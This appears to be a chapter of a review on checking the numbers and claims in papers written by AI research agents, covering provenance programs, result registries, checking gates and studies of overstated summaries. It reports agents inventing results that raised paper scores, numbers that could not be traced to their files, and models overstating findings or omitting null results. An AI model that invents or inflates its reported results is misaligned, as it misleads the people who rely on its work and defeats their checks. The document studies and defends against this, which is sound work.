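In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that converts data into another form. This value matches 24 entries, so a presence check accepts it. But the best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the program leaves the number uncertified. The team had fixed that threshold before anyone labelled a number. The human annotator agreed with the program on both this number and the previous one.

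The program can still certify a misattributed number if its label is similar enough. Suppose the words that count for a cell in the image-filter table are "filter", "test" and "accuracy", and the log lists 86.2 under "filter", "validation" and "accuracy". Two of the four different words match, so the score is 2 / (√4 × √3), or 0.58. That is far above the threshold, so the program will certify the wrong number unless a decoy scores equally well. This happens because the program searches by value and never looks up the entry for test accuracy, which is 83.9.

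### How much the program can confirm

Of the 211 labelled numbers that were results, the program certified 85, and 78 of these were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%). Value matching alone had a precision of 76%, about the same as accepting every number in the sample. Adding the context score raised precision to 92%. The decoy test didn't raise it further, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoy test therefore protects mainly against invented numbers that happen to match something.

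This precision comes with low coverage. In a typical paper, the program would certify only 23% of the results. Most uncertified results were still traceable (72% in the first sample and 57% in the second), so a team that treated "not certified" as "false" would reject more good numbers than bad ones.

In a paper with 200 results, the program would certify about 46, leaving 154 for a person to check. At 92% precision, three or four of the 46 would have the wrong source. The program is good enough for deciding what to check first, but a person should still verify the numbers that the conclusion depends on, even if the program has certified them. The program also skips whole numbers, which include the group sizes and event counts that matter most in many medical reviews.

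Better record-keeping would raise the coverage. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. In 13 cases, it had found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. In 6 cases, the decoys matched equally well because the files contained many similar results with similar labels. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. An agent can avoid many of these problems by giving each result a specific label and using the same words in the paper.

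### Adding a model to the program

The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number, the three best-matching entries and the labelling instructions. These are the results for 129 numbers that the team had not used to tune any method:

| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
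| Program | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Program and Claude agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

(The program's 54% is higher than it would be in a typical paper, because the sample contains so many certified numbers. Correcting for this reduces it to between a third and two fifths.)

Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also wrongly accepted 19 of the 47 labelled as misattributed. The program accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers of either kind.

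The program and Claude work well together. Claude accepted all 51 of the program's correct certifications and rejected five of its six wrong ones. The sample is small, but it suggests accepting the numbers that both accept and sending the rest to a person. Claude can help sort the rest, but its opinion isn't enough to accept them, since it was right only about 80% of the time when it called an uncertified number traceable. Claude also saw only the entries that the program had found, so it can't replace the program's search.

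### An agent with good headline numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 of the submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents.

One of the seven was Claude Opus 5.5, this time as the author of the papers. Its submissions met 93% of the judge's integrity criteria, about the same as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. A presence check would have passed nearly all of them, since 99% occur somewhere in its files. The judge's score was probably high because the judge, itself a language model, applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper and looked mainly at the headline results, which Claude usually reported correctly.

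The other 86% were not necessarily wrong. The team read 14 of Claude's uncertified numbers and found some that were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other numbers. Claude had calculated others while writing and never saved them.

The comparison between agents also partly reflects how easy their files are to search. The program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, which is very unlikely if it found only about a third of the traceable numbers in every agent's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that it works equally well for different agents, because it certified 50% of the traceable numbers sampled from GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% of those from the others. But they had filled about 40% of each sample with certified numbers, which makes the two percentages more similar. Claude's 14% is better understood as a sign that its numbers are hard to trace than as an estimate of how many are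 right.

### Filling tables from recorded results

Most of this searching would be unnecessary if the agent never typed the numbers itself. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a research system that works this way. While the experiments run, the software stores every result in a registry, including the averages, standard deviations and individual repeats for each condition. Code then builds the tables from the registry and gives them to the model that writes the paper. The model can read the registry but can't change it.

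After the model finishes the draft, another program extracts every number from it and looks for a match among the registered results for the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

Liu and colleagues ran the system with and without this verification step on ten topics, making three attempts at each and scoring the best paper. Three papers reached the passing score with verification and five without it, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no experiment record. Invented results evidently made the papers look better, so a team that judges an agent by the apparent quality of its papers may prefer the version that invents results.

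A registry also lets a person check one instruction per column instead of every cell. In the image-filter example, code would fill the "Test accuracy" column from the registry's entries for test accuracy. If someone wrote the code to fetch validation accuracy instead, the whole column would be wrong, but a person could spot the mistake by reading that column's instruction. Checking five instructions is much faster than checking fifteen cells, and the difference grows with the number of rows. The registry must also include differences and percentages, or a strict check will reject correct values such as the +2.5.

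*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that must supply one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. Rerunning the command will expose any number that someone has changed by hand. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026), agents recorded measurements of a thin metal and carbon film, and the notebook linked the stored values to the raw files they came from. A separate script then confirmed that the files were unchanged and reproduced all 26 stored numbers.

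A claim can be linked to a source and still describe it wrongly. Jin, Yang and colleagues (*VeriGraph*, 2026) built a data analysis agent that can attach a basic claim only to a value that its code has computed. They note that this "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". The agent could still attach the sentence "test accuracy is 86.2%" to the variable that holds the validation accuracy. The link would at least show a reviewer where to look.

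These methods help little with tables taken from published papers, which rarely come with labelled result files. For these tables, code can confirm that a quoted passage exists and that the numbers are consistent, but a person or a model has to read the table headings.

### Stopping a draft that fails

Nam and colleagues place checks, which they call gates, between the stages of writing a clinical paper. If a check fails, for instance because a count in the text doesn't match the results table, the software stops before the draft moves on. Otherwise, the wrong number would be carried into every later stage.

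The team planted 27 defects in test documents. The gates caught all 27 and raised no false alarms of the same kind on the clean versions, while a language model given a general request to find problems caught 11. This isn't a decisive win for code, because only three of the defects concerned numbers or the coverage of planned analyses, and the model caught two of those. Over half concerned style or the quality of the analysis code. Some were in files that the model never saw. The team also wrote the gates to catch these particular types of defect, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software works as intended, not what share of errors in real papers it would catch.

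Gates can also be wrong. One stopped a study of obesity and diabetes because it required a table that grouped people by whether they were obese, but the study had legitimately grouped them by whether they had diabetes. If a gate often stops good work, people will start to override it, so each alarm has to show which value or rule caused it.

### Letting models read and code calculate

Code needs numbers in a form it can process, but a paper presents them in sentences and tables. In the reviewing system Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues divide the work on numbers between models and code as follows:

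1. Two models from different companies separately read the paper and list numerical statements to test. For each one, they quote at least eight consecutive words, copy the number, and choose one of eleven types of check, such as "these percentages should add up to 100".
2. A program keeps only the statements for which both models gave the same quotation, number and type of check.
3. A third model receives the quotation and the type of check, but not the number that the others reported, and states which number it sees. If its answer differs, the program drops the statement.
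4. Python code does the calculation and compares the result with the printed number.

The third model helps prevent a misreading from making a correct paper look wrong. Because the calculation is ordinary code, anyone can rerun it to see why it failed. Finally, a model reads the whole paper for other numerical problems, and the system marks the model's findings as not verified by code.

Skepthical as a whole found 80% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers and 91% of those planted in machine learning papers, about the same as GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. In astrophysics, it found 36 of the 45 planted errors. The part of the system described above caught 27 of the 45 (60%) by itself, and other parts of the review found the other 9.

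The errors that the code missed were in statements that the models had never selected for a check. Selecting the statements is harder than checking their arithmetic. Requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms, but the code then never tests a statement that only one of them selected. For a table with a fixed layout, a team can avoid this problem by writing the checks itself and applying them to every row.

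### Correct numbers from a flawed experiment

A number can pass every check in this section and still be worthless. In one of the AutoResearchClaw runs, the agent compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Because of a fault in the experiment, all eight showed exactly zero bias. The log contained these zeros, so they were also in the registry, and the table reproduced them correctly. The paper therefore passed the check on its numbers, even though those numbers couldn't be used to answer its research question.

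Code can flag eight identical results if someone has thought to look for them. The system's instructions call for a short trial run that prints a warning when all conditions score the same, yet the paper still reported the zeros. In another run on the same topic, a person asked the system to check whether the methods produced different outcomes, and the resulting paper contained a meaningful comparison. Other faults don't produce a suspicious pattern such as identical scores. If an agent accidentally includes test images in the training data, the reported accuracy will be far too high but will look plausible and match the log.

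Even a formal proof can't catch every error. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, had AI agents solve four small scientific problems and prove their answers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One problem was to predict when a cup of coffee would cool to 60 °C. Lean can confirm that the predicted time follows from the assumed cup, room temperature and law of heat loss, but not that those assumptions are accurate.

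The researchers therefore had a person review the assumptions and conclusions, which typically took up about 30 lines, while the computer checked about 300 lines of proof. A team could divide the work on a results table similarly. Code would check the cells, and a person would read a short list stating which data the agent used, how it separated training from testing, and which runs it left out.

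## If the table is right, is the summary right too?

A summary of a correct table can still be wrong, because its numbers can all be correct while its sentences claim more than the evidence supports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven AI research systems on four sets of questions. In every case, at least 22% of the main claims in a system's reports were materially stronger than the cited sources justified. Checking claims one at a time exposes many such problems, but it can't reveal a result that the summary leaves out.

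### How correct numbers mislead

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial paper reported that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. The summary from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients, but omitted the doses, the duration, the comparison with a placebo and the null result on body mass index.

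In another abstract from their collection, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change from past to present tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. Women with healthier habits may differ in other ways that affect their risk.

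A summary can also extend a finding to a broader group than the one studied, whether the group consists of people or of things such as models. In the study by Singha Roy and colleagues, one research system generated the claim that a whole family of image models needs fewer parameters and is easier to train, when the evidence covered only some models in particular comparisons. Another generated the claim that three techniques, each of which reduces computation in some settings, work together, although none of the cited sources had tested the combination.

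Choosing a favourable comparison is harder to notice, because the reported result may be accurate. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, a study of cancer trials, lists patterns that many readers would find questionable, including conclusions that report a gain in one subgroup of patients or don't mention the trial's main outcome.

### How often models overstate results

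Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from ten models. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantifier such as "many", put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Then they compared each summary with its original. These are the results for 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Generalised conclusions, simple request | Generalised conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
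|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Every model in the table except Claude produced worse summaries when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full medical journal articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. This comparison did not include Claude, which had stayed closest to the originals when summarising abstracts.

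These figures overstate the harm. Changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as an overgeneralisation even if the summary keeps every other detail. The team also checked only whether the original text had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

The models are now old, but Singha Roy and colleagues found a similar problem in much newer ones. They used a model to pick out each report's main conclusions and search the cited documents for evidence for and against them. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They counted a score of 3 or more as materially overstated. On the largest set of questions, the share of overstated conclusions was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

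The scoring model was probably too strict. A person who rated some of the same claims agreed with only 62% of its scores of 3 or more. The differences between systems are so large that they are probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

One likely cause is that the systems rarely opened the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which may leave out the qualifications in the full text. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match the strength of claims to the evidence, or with both.

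| What the model received | Overstated claims, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated claims, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the overstated claims, so a team should provide both. The summaries still need checking, because at a rate of 12%, a summary with five main claims has a 47% chance of containing at least one overstated claim, if the errors are independent.

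Models may also be biased toward sweeping statements. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, while only 6% of people did. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

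### Checking one claim at a time

People who give a single verdict on a whole summary tend to overlook individual errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries, largely of news articles, that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the source. They had five models judge each sentence separately. A person then reread a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported. The original raters had apparently accepted summaries that were mostly right.

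A check of single claims avoids this by requiring a separate decision on each:

1. Split the summary into single statements. "Filter A raised accuracy but lengthened training" contains two.
2. Link each statement to the table cell or passage that supports it. If a statement combines several results, look for evidence on the combination.
3. Compare the number, the direction of the effect, the scope and the certainty. Scope covers who or what the researchers studied, for how long and under which conditions. Certainty includes whether the study could show a cause.
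4. Read the source again for results and qualifications that the summary leaves out.

Code can help check the numbers in the third step by tracing them to result files, but a person or a model has to judge scope and certainty.

Suppose the agent in the image-filter example writes five statements, and every number in them matches the correct table.

| Statement | Supporting cells | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
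| Filter A reached a test accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 81.4% for the baseline. | Both test accuracies | Supported |
| Training with Filter A took 126 minutes instead of 90. | Both training times | Supported |
| The longer training produced the gain of 2.5 points. | The gain, but nothing on its cause | Fails on certainty: no run changed only the training time |
| Peak memory barely changed, from 9.8 GB to 9.9 GB. | Both memory values | Supported |
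| Filter A improves small image classifiers by 2.5 points. | The gain | Fails on scope: the agent tested one classifier on one dataset |

The agent should either delete the third statement or test it by training the baseline for 126 minutes. The last statement needs only narrower wording, such as "Filter A improved this classifier by 2.5 points on this dataset".

Even after these corrections, the summary is misleading because it omits Filter B, which lost 0.7 points and completed only two of its five repeats. A reader would conclude that the agent had tried one filter and that it worked. As with a missing table row, the checker will notice the omission only if she starts from the results instead of the summary.

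### Which part of a paper to check against

A published paper's abstract is a poor reference for checking the scope and certainty of a summary. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. A summary can therefore match the abstract and still overstate the finding.

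MIDAS warns researchers about "summary drift", in which a model makes findings look more consistent or conclusive than they are. It suggests that reading the abstracts is usually enough to catch this. Thelwall's results are a reason to also check important claims against the results and discussion sections.

Abstracts can also contain simple factual errors. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* that the trials they examined came from 11 countries, but their results section lists 14.

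### How far checkers agree

Agreement between two people depends on how specific the question is. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Peters and Chin-Yee asked narrow questions about wording, such as whether a conclusion was in the present tense, and reached a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95. In the study by Singha Roy and colleagues, two people scored 73 claims on the five-point scale. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point on 96%. Their kappa was 0.62 on whether a claim was materially overstated.

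Automated scores reach a similar level of agreement. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used models to score how far the claims in machine learning papers exceeded the papers' own evidence. On 30 claims, agreement between these scores and the ratings of two researchers with PhD-level expertise was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

Two careful checkers will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is too broad. The easiest way to settle it is usually to add the missing condition or put the result in the past tense. These edits barely reduce persuasiveness. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, participants rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than sweeping present-tense ones, and as applying to fewer people.

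### Why omissions are so hard to find

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text to inspect. A summary can lack an essential statement even if every statement it contains passes a check.

In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues had Elicit extract seven kinds of information from 20 trials and compared its answers with summaries by trained reviewers on a nursing website. Only 4.3% of all entries differed outright from the human version. But for "intervention effects", the field that described the results, 19 of the 20 entries were only "partially equal", meaning that Elicit gave some of the same information but left out important data. None of the entries in that field differed outright, so someone who checked only what Elicit had written would probably have found little wrong.

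The 95% is not an error rate. Bianchi and colleagues note that Elicit may have prioritised different information from the reviewers, and one person made the initial classification by comparing English entries with German ones. Elicit also couldn't read figures at the time, and it has changed considerably since.

A better test removes a known fact from an otherwise complete text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this with notes on medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single error. Eight versions of an AI reviewer scored the notes against the transcript of the consultation. The reviewers gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

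Rewording the question and combining several votes did not produce a usable detector. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, because it replaced the vague question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. Another version, which did everything in a single request, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, for example when a doctor's impression mentioned an examination finding that was gone from the examination section.

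Karkehabadi and colleagues looked for omissions more indirectly. They changed one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measured how much less likely a model then considered the same summary to be. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and change little if the summary omits it. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method ranked an incomplete summary as more suspicious than a complete one 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best method that didn't alter the source. But correcting for the effect of merely rewording the source reduced this to 59% to 62%, which eliminated the advantage. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, which is hard without knowing what is missing.

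People may be better than models at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions in clinical notes about as often as other errors, although people in Panko's spreadsheet experiment found omissions much harder to catch. The study of cancer trials suggests another test for results summaries. Its researchers asked models whether a trial had succeeded, once with the title and abstract and once with only the conclusions. If a model correctly judged a trial negative from the abstract but positive from the conclusions, the conclusions had probably left out or obscured the main result. A team could compare a model's answers from a table and from its summary in the same way. This test will sometimes raise false alarms. In two of the ten trials where OpenAI's o1 was misled, the conclusions clearly stated which group did better, but the model failed to identify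 which group had received the new treatment.

### Why a second summary is hard to compare

Re-extraction works for numbers because two people who read the same cell should get the same value. But when two people's summaries of a paper differ, often neither is wrong, as with the interpretive questions in the study by Long and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that experts asked to identify the limitations of cancer papers generally gave different but complementary answers. The models in that study tended to emphasise the same limitations as each other, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that a summary is complete.

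Splitting summaries into single facts can make them easier to compare. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses this method to measure the share of facts in a model's conclusion that the source supports (precision) and the share of facts in the original authors' conclusion that the model included (recall). Recall can reveal omissions only if the reference is complete. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinical notes from two public collections that researchers use as references, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note.

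What a complete summary should contain also depends on its readers. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which evaluates summaries of clinical trials, emphasises dosing and patient selection for doctors, the balance of risks and benefits for patients, and the main outcomes and comparative effectiveness for those who pay for treatment.

A more practical alternative is for a second person to read the source before seeing the summary and list the findings the summary must contain. The list should include the main outcome, every planned comparison, any null results, and any conditions that would change a reader's conclusion. She can then look for each item in the summary. For the image-filter experiment, the list would include Filter B, with its accuracy of 80.7% and its two completed repeats, so she would easily notice if the summary omitted it.
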